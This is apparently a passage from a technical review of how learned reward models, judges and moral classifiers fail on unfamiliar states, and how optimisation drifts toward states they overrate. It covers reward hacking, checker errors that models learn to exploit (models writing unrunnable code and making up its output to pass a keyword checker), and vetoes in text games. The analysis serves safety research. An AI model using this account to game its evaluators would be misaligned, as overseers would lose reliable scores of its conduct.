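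Either default would disable the veto in the Infocom games. If the classifier flags nothing, there is obviously no veto. If it flags everything, each command loses 10 points, and the penalty cancels out of the agent's choice:

$$\frac{e^{Q(s,a) - 10}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b) - 10}} = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The agent would choose exactly as it would without a classifier. (A strict ban would instead leave it with no permitted action.)

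Designers can use the fallback to make an evaluator more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer to an image question: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten labels, the average reward for naming any particular one is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so a network that falls back on averages prefers to abstain. These networks did abstain more as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers that trained on the same images almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct label in their data.

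Reward models trained on comparisons have no such natural default. Their training uses only the differences between rewards, so the data don't determine whether the fallback score is above or below the scores for familiar conduct. Kang and colleagues tested other loss functions, so these reward models may not follow the pattern at all.

### A cue that stops tracking what matters

An evaluator can also match every training judgement by relying on a feature that merely accompanies what people care about. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They built a small grid world with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from images taken before and after each move of an expert agent.

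The network's outputs closely matched the true reward, but it had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move, and 1 if none is. With a single block, this rule always agrees with the true reward, because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the network had learned this rule by testing it on hand-made images. When they deleted the block, the network gave a reward of about 1 to an agent that had reached nothing. When they added a second block, it gave about 0 for reaching either one, and with many blocks the reward was strongly negative.

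Michaud and colleagues then used these faulty scores to train a new agent in a world with two goals, and it did almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Every score was too low, but reaching a goal still earned about 0 while other moves earned slightly less, so the moves were still ranked correctly. They also described a hypothetical case where the ranking would be wrong, in which touching a certain object removes all the goal blocks. The learned reward would draw the agent to that object, and the agent would achieve nothing.

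Evaluators that issue verdicts are more fragile than this result suggests, since a verdict depends on the score itself as well as the ranking. With a pass mark of 0.5, the grid-world network would have marked every success in the two-goal world as a failure. Or suppose that in every training scene where someone was harmed, someone also protested. An evaluator that only detects protests would fit the training data perfectly, but it would approve of robbing a sleeping person and flag a noisy but friendly argument.

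*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes the same problem in robots. A person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop to teach a robot to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects, but the robot learns to avoid laptops. A reward like that would penalise carrying a dry notebook over the laptop but not carrying coffee over a phone.

GIFT uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer the intention behind the demonstrations and then to match each new object with a training object that plays the same role. The original reward function then scores the new object as if it were the training object. When the task was to pack art supplies, methods that match objects by appearance or name tended to treat a toothbrush as a paintbrush and to overlook modelling clay. In simulations with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT was better at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer, beating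 the next best method by 20% on two tasks and 7% on two others.

The language model does the generalising, while the reward function generalises no better than before, so the result now depends on whether the language model infers the right intention. Amin and colleagues report that the inferred intentions can vary unpredictably in how abstract they are, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when uncertain. The tests also supplied written descriptions of the objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to produce itself.

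*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can still work after losing one cue but fail after losing two. The researchers trained a simulator on recordings of a car-racing game. A person drove in the simulator, compared pairs of clips and gave reasons for each choice, such as the car leaving the road. A reward model was trained on these judgments. To drive the car in the real game, a planner tried many random action sequences in the simulator and picked the one with the highest reward predicted by the model.

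The car coped with driving the track in the opposite direction and with a wider road. It also stayed competitive when either the grass or the road changed colour. When both changed, its performance fell significantly, though Kazantzidis and colleagues give no figures for this test. They think the most likely explanation is that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass, and that either colour alone was enough to guide the car.

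That explanation is plausible but unproven. The learned simulator was not trained on the new colours either, and its image encoder processes the track images before they reach the reward model. The fault could be in the encoding, the predictions, the reward or some mixture.

### Reward models on translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) provided early measurements for reward models that score text. They tested how often a reward model trained on English summaries picked the summary that people preferred. They then translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German.

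They also measured *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 of them should be right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
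| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Translating the prompts lowered the score much less. This difference matters for exploration because an exploring agent mostly changes its own behaviour, which corresponds to the responses.

To vary the degree of unfamiliarity, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With mildly scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavily scrambled ones, confidence dropped as well and calibration became excellent, even better than on normal text. A fallback to a constant score would look like this, since two summaries with equal rewards give a confidence of 50%. The worst calibration was therefore just outside the familiar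 range, which is where an agent that explores in small steps would arrive first. (For heavily scrambled text, it is also doubtful that the original human preference still applies.)

### Newer evaluators

The model in that study was small by current standards, and designers increasingly use large language models as judges, either directly or after further training. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is often called a *generative* reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, collects comparisons between generative and ordinary reward models built on the same language model. In one comparison, the evaluator chose among 32 answers to each physics question, and physics was outside its training domain. The ordinary model chose a correct answer about 64% of the time, and the generative model about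 73%.

Stronger language models also tend to be better judges. When Liu and colleagues asked models to assess solutions to programming problems, OpenAI's o3 was right 93% of the time, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 59% of the time. But the experiment compares models of different ability and doesn't separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones.

Some evaluators score no lower on outside data. *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video, scored 78.5% on new examples from its own dataset and 80.1% on outside data when judging physical realism and deformities, though the outside examples may have been easier. Variety in the training data helped in *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which tested an evaluator that predicts whether an agent will complete a task. The evaluator judged new tasks, using four labelled successes and four labelled failures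 of each task as a guide. It ranked a random success above a random failure about 86% of the time for an agent whose behaviour it had trained on. For an unfamiliar agent, it did so 80% of the time after training on one other agent and 84% after training on two.

Other recent evaluators still fail badly when the task changes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a robot reward model that learned from examples of opening a drawer. When the task was closing the drawer, its accuracy at comparing two situations fell from 93% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Much of the drop came from random movements, which should have received almost no reward but got some. This is a concern for exploration because it produces many such movements. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward model that hadn't trained on a new scene gave what the paper calls a meaningless reward, while one based on a learned simulator of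 the world still worked. Training a language-model judge on more subjects doesn't guarantee wide transfer either. *RM-OPD* (2026) combined specialists from three domains into one judge, which scored 61.0% on ordinary chat, compared with 59.4% for its base model. Liu and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on mathematics carried over fairly well to physics and chemistry but declined significantly on psychology and history, which presumably have more in common with ethical judgement.

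Learned evaluators also do worse on long tasks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reward models, generative reward models and general-purpose language models on records of agents using software tools, including cases where the agent should refuse a harmful request. All three did sharply worse on long records. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that on the longest quarter of its records, judges' accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their success at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. The most advanced models generally declined less than smaller open ones. Judges also had trouble telling acceptable exploration from pointless repetition, so exploratory steps are hard to score even in familiar settings.

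These tests measure length, which is an imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity. A long record may contain only routine steps, and a very short one may consist of a single unprecedented action. Most of the tests also cover judgments of whether an answer or a step was correct, which is usually easier to establish than whether it was ethical. A more direct test would compare one judge's moral verdicts on familiar scenes with its verdicts on scenes an exploring agent reached, counting false approvals and false alarms separately.

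Few of these studies report the direction of the errors, but *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) does for 292 attempts at tasks on websites. Language-model judges that gave a probability of success were strict. They recognised only 35% to 65% of the real successes, and 11% to 23% of the attempts they passed had failed. They did much worse at spotting unintended side effects, which is closer to an ethical evaluator's job than judging task success. Their scores there were 27% to 34% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so either they missed about two-thirds or more of the side effects or about two-thirds or more of their warnings were false. One specialised judge never put the probability of a side effect above 42.5%, so with a threshold of 50% it approved all 19 attempts that had one, though 19 is a small sample.

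Using several judges might not expose errors like these. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in different languages and cultures, three judges agreed with each other on 94.1% of items, and all three were slightly more lenient than the human annotators.

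## How wrong scores steer training without deliberate exploitation

An evaluator can steer an agent toward conduct it overrates even if it underrates conduct just as often. The agent repeats what scores well and drops what scores badly, so the conduct that survives tends to be overrated. Ordinary learning is therefore enough to make the agent exploit the evaluator.

### Filtering by approval

Suppose an exploring agent comes across 1,000 new states, 100 of which are harmful, and enters only those that its evaluator approves. If the evaluator is wrong 5% of the time about harmful and harmless states alike, it approves 5 harmful states and 855 harmless ones. The share of harm among the approved states is

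$$\frac{5}{5 + 855} \approx 0.6\%$$

An evaluator that is wrong 30% of the time approves 30 harmful states and 630 harmless ones, so 4.5% of the states it approves are harmful. Both shares are lower than the 10% the agent would meet with no filter. But raising the error rate sixfold raises the harmful share nearly eightfold, because the worse evaluator also rejects more harmless states.

The 30% evaluator makes 270 false alarms and 30 false approvals. The agent never enters the states that the evaluator wrongly flagged, so all the errors in the states it does enter are false approvals.

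Where the errors fall also matters. Fifty errors in 1,000 is a 5% error rate, but if all fifty are on harmful states, 50 of the 950 states the agent enters are harmful, or 5.3%, which is more harm than the 30% evaluator allowed.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much a filter of this kind overestimates the options it accepts. If an option has a true value of −1 and its score has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a filter that accepts any score above zero will accept the option about 16% of the time. The accepted scores are too high by 1.53 on average, even though the average error over all attempts is zero.

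### Choosing the highest score

An agent that picks the best-scoring option creates the same bias without any threshold. Suppose all the options are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score then overstates the truth on average by about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100, and 3.9 with 10,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on this average for $N$ options, which is about 3.0 for 100.

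The agent loses nothing in this example, because every option is as good as the others. The harm comes when options differ. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* splits the winner's lead over the average option into two parts:

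$$\underbrace{h^2 \sigma \kappa_N}_{\text{real}} + \underbrace{(1 - h^2)\,\sigma \kappa_N}_{\text{error}}$$

The second part is the "optimizer's curse", which the paper credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 options is 1.8 points better than average but looks 3.5 points better. If the errors' standard deviation rises to 3, it is only 0.8 points better but looks 7.9 points better.

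Errors are usually larger in unfamiliar states, so choosing the highest score favors those states. Suppose that 90 of the 100 options are familiar, with a typical error of 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 2. All are equally good, and the errors still average zero. One of the 10 unfamiliar options gets the top score about 95% of the time. An agent that picks the best-scoring option would keep moving outside the evaluator's training data, even with no exploration bonus.

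More data doesn't always fix this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a treatment whose benefit rises with the dose to a peak, then falls to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data spread evenly over all doses. The line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the maximum. If the peak is at 80% of that dose, the line predicts 90% of the best possible benefit, but the patient gets none. The model can be fairly accurate on average and still be badly wrong at the dose it is used to choose.

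### Errors that travel backwards

Many agents don't pick actions by their immediate score. They use the estimated return, or value, $Q(s,a)$, which they learn partly from their own estimates for the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the target for Q-learning as

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum tends to fall on an overrated action in the next state $s'$, and the target then passes most of that action's error to the state before. If the action's value is 10 points too high and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 9 points one step earlier and still about 3.5 points ten steps earlier. The agent may therefore turn toward the misjudged state many steps before reaching it.

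*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) analysed this problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The action with the highest estimated value may be one that never occurs in the data. Its estimate may then be wildly wrong, but the agent still uses it as a training target.

An agent that can act can partly correct its overestimates by trying the overrated action, getting a lower reward than it expected and lowering its estimate. This doesn't work when the error is in the evaluator that supplies the reward, because the agent gets the same wrong score every time it tries the action. Its value estimates can then be perfectly accurate about the reward and still lead it to choose the wrong actions.

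Small errors can also accumulate. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that if each backward step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, then $D$ steps add at most $D\epsilon$. Discounting by a factor of $\gamma$ per step limits the total to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.1 per step over 100 steps, the bound is 10 without discounting and 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Safety critics have the opposite bias, because the agent looks for low estimates of harm. Suppose ten actions each carry a 20% risk, and the critic's estimates have an error of 5 percentage points. The lowest estimate averages about 12%, so under a limit of 15% the agent will usually find an action that looks safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compared critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for two training methods, and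 found the estimates consistently and significantly too low in several environments.

Low estimates can also weaken the penalty for harm. Many methods with a cost limit multiply the estimated cost by a weight, which they raise when the estimate is over the limit and lower when it is under. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an estimate wrongly under the limit makes the weight fall when it should rise. When they ran a standard method of this type on two example tasks, it severely underestimated costs and frequently violated the limit. In both papers the environment reported each immediate cost correctly, but a moral evaluator supplying the costs would add its own errors.

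### Exponential reweighting

With the usual KL penalty and no cost limit, the objective in language-model training is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the policy that maximises it has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second equation for $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the first. For each prompt, the objective becomes

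$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The evaluator's score is the true reward plus an error, $r = r_{\text{true}} + e$. The formula multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r_{\text{true}}/\beta)$ and again by $\exp(e/\beta)$, so the effect of an error grows exponentially with its size. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator scores it 5 points above all the others. The ideal policy gives that answer 1.2% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 13% with $\beta = 1$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.5$.

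Errors that average zero don't cancel out either. Across many answers with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average multiplier is $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, which is greater than 1 and grows quickly with $\sigma$. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers are unfamiliar to the evaluator, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on those answers and 0.5 on the rest. If all answers are equally good and $\beta = 1$, the share of unfamiliar answers rises from 10% to 42%.

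Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, conclude that a small average error on the reference model's outputs does not by itself guarantee a good policy, because the exponential in the formula can magnify mild errors where the reward is high. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, but a real run may stop well short of it and can't directly reinforce an answer the model never samples.

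### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some evaluator errors do little damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic, using a perfect checker to which they added errors. When they randomly flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either right or wrong answers, training was slower but ended at about the same accuracy. A wrong answer that passed once would probably fail another time, so training did not consistently reinforce it.

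A learned evaluator usually gives the same input the same score every time, so its errors persist and the agent can return to them, even though they may look random across inputs. Egashira and colleagues imitated such errors by accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that accuracy levelled off at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 86% for a perfect checker.

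The difference came from the behaviour that went with each word. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum, but to use "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing a word really are. Common words with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while rare ones tended to die out because the model seldom produced them and its genuine successes came from other behaviour. More exploration might make rare patterns common enough to reinforce, but the experiments didn't vary exploration.

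Persistent scoring errors don't always come to dominate training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 short programming problems, with five runs for each of two checkers and everything else the same. One checker used the roughly three tests that come with each problem. The other used about a hundred extra tests per problem, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests.

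The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the two groups finished only 0.2 points apart. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15% throughout training. About half of these programs were wrong, and most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests or other technicalities. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded errors the model already made and didn't teach it to make more.

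One reason is that a passing program earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so training doesn't favor the wrong one when the model's attempts at a problem include both. A reward model, by contrast, can score a mistake above every correct answer. Zhang's result also covers only 400 training steps and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and also found that the damage generally depended more on whether the model could find and repeat an error than on how often the checker was wrong. They warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. They found no studies that trained a model on tasks in which an agent acts over many steps.

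### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

A reward model can look good because the agent that trained alongside it behaves well. To test the reward model itself, researchers can freeze it and use it to train a new agent from scratch. In an Atari example from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the new agent's score under the frozen reward model rose during training while its actual game score fell sharply.

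McKinney and colleagues studied this systematically in 2022 and 2023. They call the original agent the "sampler" and the new one the "relearner". Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses a little for effort. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips of the sampler's behaviour. A program made these comparisons using the true reward. They trained the sampler for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, froze them and trained five relearners on each.

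Samplers that practised for longer ran better, but their reward models produced worse new agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons caused this. After 8 million steps, most clips showed a robot that already ran well, whereas after 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts by flailing about, and a reward model trained on few examples of flailing may not give higher scores to movements that are improvements. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by changing only the mix of clips.

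The two-room task, a grid of 20 by 20 cells, shows more directly what spuriously high scores in the outer room can do. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. (Averaging five networks removed these failures.)

In this task, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training the new agents by trial and error. The failures therefore show what the wrong scores lead a policy to do, but not how often a randomly exploring beginner would wander through the gap.

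In a grid world, a 10-by-10 room with one goal, new agents did slightly better than their samplers, and giving the samplers more practice didn't make the new agents significantly worse. By one measure, the learned reward got further from the true reward after 400,000 steps, but the agents still reached the goal. The study's environments were very simple, and McKinney and colleagues say it's unclear whether failures in more complex tasks have the same cause.

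Later results are mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on rewards corrected using human preferences. Most did well, even with extra training, but in a blood glucose monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models after an initial training phase, and in five of seven tasks its agents matched agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, that phase consisted of random exploration. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, since the reward model's training data included the kind of behaviour agents produce when they start learning. The frozen model failed in the other tasks, and in Absent Supervisor the agent's performance collapsed.

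### Separating drift from exploitation

A new agent may fail on a frozen reward because it wandered into states that the reward model misjudges, because high scores drew it there, or because the scores were too uninformative for it to learn anything. In the Atari example, the growing gap between the two scores suggests exploitation. The HalfCheetah results are harder to interpret because the published learning curves show only the true reward. The agents were probably following the learned reward's errors if it rose, or getting too little guidance from it if it also stayed low.

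Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a change in the data. In a small two-dimensional example, their reward model ranked the first policy's actions well but became less accurate as training moved away from that first policy, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They then retrained reward models on the old human judgements, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to produce. In a summarisation task, this raised the share of answers that beat a reference summary from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model.

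That improvement is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. The method also moved the reference point of the KL penalty, and in a separate comparison that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. Even a clear loss of accuracy wouldn't show whether the policy had moved because it was following the errors or for other reasons.

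A cleaner test would need an environment with an oracle, so that researchers know the true score of every state. They could train three groups of agents with the same starting weights and exploration settings. One group would learn from the oracle's score $r_{\text{true}}$ and another from the frozen evaluator's score $\hat r$. The third would learn from a mirrored score,

$$r_{\text{mirror}} = 2\,r_{\text{true}} - \hat r$$

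which has errors of the same size in the same places but in the opposite direction. If the evaluator overrates a state by 3 points, the mirrored score underrates it by 3.

The researchers would then count visits to the states that $\hat r$ overrates. If all three groups go there equally often, the cause is drift. If instead the oracle's agents spend 10% of their time there, the evaluator's agents 25% and the mirrored agents 4%, then the oracle's 10% is a rough estimate of drift, and the 15-point difference between the oracle's and the evaluator's agents is the effect of the wrong scores. Repeating the test with more and less exploration would show whether exploration increases drift, creates more opportunities for exploitation, or both. Measuring visits throughout training would also help distinguish the two, since drift can start with the first random steps while exploitation takes time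 to build up.

Zhang's experiment comes closest to this design. It changes only the checker, includes untrained models for comparison and tests for growth during training. But it keeps exploration fixed, and each attempt is a single program, so no early action can lead the model into a new environment.

Outside a test environment, no oracle supplies the true scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a policy's over-optimisation of its reward is hard even to detect without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

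## Moral classifiers tested in games they were not trained on

Text games with moral annotations are one of the few settings that provide a perfect moral classifier, or oracle, because the annotations record which actions are wrong. Researchers can run the same agent with the oracle and with a learned classifier, and compare how much harm it does in each case. Hendrycks and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 for their ETHICS classifier in the Infocom games.

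### The Infocom results

Each agent played 25 games from five starting points per game, with up to 100 actions per attempt. The immorality score totals the severity of the harm the agent does to others in one attempt, counting killing a person as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1. The oracle's veto carried the same 10-point penalty as the classifier's, but the annotations determined which commands were immoral.

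| Evaluator and how it acted | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty on the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, penalty on the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier's veto cut immorality by 39% and barely slowed the agent's progress. (The paper's text reports a 64% cut, which its tables don't support.) The oracle's veto cut immorality by 96%. The way the evaluator was connected to the agent mattered as well as its accuracy. Even the oracle left an immorality score of 1.26 when it could only subtract half a point from the reward.

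Adding the classifier lowered the agent's immorality score in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them account for about half of the total reduction. The score dropped from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games, it fell by about 26%. In *Cutthroats*, the score was higher with the classifier (2.39) than without it (1.76).

The veto reduced harm at every stage of training, including while the agent was still exploring. The reductions ranged from 22% to 51% across the five starting points in the story, with no clear trend from earlier to later starts. That isn't surprising, because the games were unfamiliar to the classifier from the first move.

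### What the gap to the oracle includes

It is tempting to read the difference between 1.90 and 0.13 as the price of unfamiliar scenes, but several other things contribute to it.

Missing context may be the largest problem. The classifier receives only the command, while the oracle draws on the game's source code, which determines who owns an object and what happens when the player takes it.

The classifier was also weak on familiar kinds of question, scoring 63.4% on a hard test set of everyday moral judgements, where guessing would score about 50%. For the games, Hendrycks and colleagues generated 100 candidate commands at each step of an expert's walkthrough. Given one immoral and one harmless command, the classifier scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier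 lost in the games.

In one respect, the test was easier than a real deployment. The team set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless commands in these same games. A designer who has no labels for a new environment can't set the threshold this way, and might get far more false alarms or far fewer.

The average score also doesn't show which immoral acts the agent still commits. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a second model, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, and flagged commands it rated as very unpleasant. This model was worse than the moral classifier at separating immoral commands from harmless ones (59.4%), and the agent's immorality score was higher with it (2.44). But for third-degree acts, such as killing and torture, the agent's score was 0.040 with this model, compared with 0.054 with the moral classifier.

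### How firm the oracle's labels are

The oracle's score is close to zero partly because the same annotations determine both its vetoes and its violation count. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked those annotations against the views of crowdworkers. They picked 210 game states marked as morally relevant in the source code and showed each one, with the 15 preceding turns, to five crowdworkers.

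The workers considered 81% of the situations morally relevant. They agreed with the annotation on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, on who was affected as well 50% of the time, and on the full label, including its degree, only 24% of the time. If the 67% is a share of all the situations, more than half of the 33% disagreement was about whether the act was morally relevant.

The original annotators had agreed with each other far more. When two of them labelled the same 42 scenarios, they chose the same broad category every time and the same degree 95% of the time. But they were applying a shared rubric to source code. The rubric marks an act as bad if it has any bad aspect, so breaking into a house is bad even if the player has an excellent reason. Many readers of the scene may therefore agree with some of the classifier's "errors". The crowdworkers also disagreed among themselves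 about what was good or bad, with agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built an agent, GALAD, whose evaluator sees some context. The evaluator is a version of Delphi, which is right about 92.8% of unseen examples from its own collection of everyday judgements, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and was too slow to consult at every step, so the team used it in advance. They took transcripts of other text games and had Delphi score each command $a$ together with the two preceding passages of game text, $c$. They then trained the small model that proposes the agent's commands, weighting its loss on each example by

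$$1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c, a)$$

(times a constant). A command that Delphi rates 90% likely to be bad therefore counts a tenth as much as one it rates 0% likely to be bad, and the model learns to propose such commands less often.

Because of the disagreement over degrees, this team counted harmful acts without weighting them by severity, and included harm to the agent itself. The count was 2.35 with no evaluator, 1.48 with the ETHICS classifier's veto, 1.26 for GALAD and 0.45 for GALAD with an oracle's veto added. GALAD, which used a much larger evaluator with some context, had a count 15% lower than the ETHICS classifier's. (The 25% in the paper's abstract matches the fall in harm per percentage point of the game completed.) GALAD alone still had almost three times as many harmful acts as GALAD with the oracle.

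In another comparison, they kept the ETHICS classifier's veto but retrained the command-proposing model on more transcripts, which made it better at suggesting commands that the game accepts. The agent's completion rate rose slightly, from 3.39% to 3.62%, but its harm count rose by 46%, from 1.48 to 2.16. The classifier may have misjudged a larger share of the new commands, or the retrained model may have proposed more harmful ones. Testing the retrained model without the classifier would have helped to separate these explanations, but the team didn't do this.

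### Classifiers trained on other games

A better test of how unfamiliarity affects a classifier would show it the whole scene and train it on the same kind of labels used in the test. Mujtaba and colleagues came closer with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a menu, and each option carries labels for particular wrongs. They trained a separate classifier for each label on one set of games and tested it on others with substantially different content.

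On the held-out games, the classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, meaning they caught about nine in ten of the actions they should have flagged. False alarms were much more common than false approvals, and the average F1 score was only 24.4%. The classifier for stealing caught 97.6% of thefts, but its F1 of 11.7% implies only about 6% of its flags were correct. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most wrongs are rare. Killing and trespassing had nearly 100 examples each, against almost 20,000 scenes without them, so a classifier for either that never flagged anything would have been more than 99% accurate.

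These false alarms do less damage than they would with a fixed threshold, because of the way the classifiers steer the agent. If $C(a)$ is a classifier's raw score for option $a$, with higher scores for likelier violations, the agent picks $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,\frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-C(b)}}$$

where $P_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the agent's own value estimates. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent ignores the classifier, and with $\alpha = 1$ it follows nothing else. Suppose that a menu has two options, with scores of 2 and −1. At $\alpha = 1$ the agent picks the higher-scoring one about 5% of the time. If an unfamiliar scene pushes both scores up by 3 points, nothing changes, for the same reason that flagging every command has no effect in the Infocom games. The mistakes that matter are differences between options, above all scoring the worse one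 as the better.

The team tested the steering in ten of the held-out games, scoring violations on a scale where an agent that picks actions at random gets 100. The unguided agent, trained only to win points, scored 162.05 across all violations. Agents guided by the classifiers alone averaged 94.7, and the oracle agents averaged 82.3. But each guided agent was steered away from only one kind of violation, so its score for that kind is more informative than its total.

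Comparing the guided agent with the unguided one also makes the classifier look better than it is. Many of these games reward wrongdoing, so an agent can commit fewer violations just by not pursuing points, as the random agent does. At $\alpha = 1$ the guided agent ignores points and earns 11.9% of those available, about the same as random play, while the unguided agent earns 29.7%. A fairer measure of the classifier is how far it moves the agent from the random agent's score of 100 toward the oracle's score.

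| Kind of wrong | Unguided | Classifier | Oracle | Share of the gap from random to oracle closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | 171.5 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 75% |
| Killing | 162.2 | 50.4 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Deception | 141.8 | 64.6 | 33.8 | 54% |
| Stealing | 134.4 | 71.4 | 43.0 | 50% |
| Non-physical harm | 184.8 | 59.2 | 16.0 | 49% |
| Spying | 130.3 | 78.1 | 44.2 | 39% |
| Manipulation | 167.2 | 76.2 | 30.0 | 34% |
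| Trespassing | 197.3 | 82.8 | 43.7 | 31% |
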